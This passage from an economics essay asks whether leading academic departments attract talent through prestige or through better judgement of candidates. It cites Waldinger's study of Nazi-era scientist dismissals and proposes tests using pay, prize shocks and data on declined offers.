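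German history offers some support for the importance of people. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists with the wartime bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted, whereas departments recovered from losing 10% of their buildings and equipment, which lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations. A 2016 draft of *Recruiting Talent*, by Board and colleagues, cites Waldinger's related finding that departments which lost star scientists made worse appointments from then on. These departments may have lost their best judges of talent, but good candidates may also have avoided a department without stars, as the prestige account would predict.

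### Prestige or judgement?

Data on who works where can't separate the two accounts. Board and colleagues show that if all candidates also like having talented colleagues, the same people end up at the same employers and only their pay changes. Pay data are therefore more useful. A leading department has to pay more than its rivals to attract better applicants if candidates care only about money, but it may be able to pay less if they value its prestige.

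A candidate who turns down $130,000 from an ordinary department for $120,000 from a famous one values something besides pay, which may be prestige, a lighter teaching load or a better laboratory. A sudden change in prestige would give a cleaner test. When a professor wins a famous prize, the department's prestige rises immediately, but its hiring committee is no better at judging applicants than before. If candidates with several offers then choose that department more often at the same pay, prestige matters. Comparing departments whose professors narrowly won a prize with those whose professors narrowly missed it would help rule out other causes.

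Testing whether leading departments judge candidates better requires data on people who turned down their offers. These people can be compared with colleagues in the departments they joined who had equally good records when hired. If those who turned down the offers later do better work, the leading departments probably noticed something that wasn't in the candidates' records. The leading departments' resources can't explain the difference, because these candidates never used them.

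A list of offers would also let researchers look for concession among departments. Sometimes a candidate chooses between two nearly equal offers. If the department she rejects makes safer offers the following spring, while the one she joins keeps pursuing the best candidates, the loser is giving way as the hiring model predicts.
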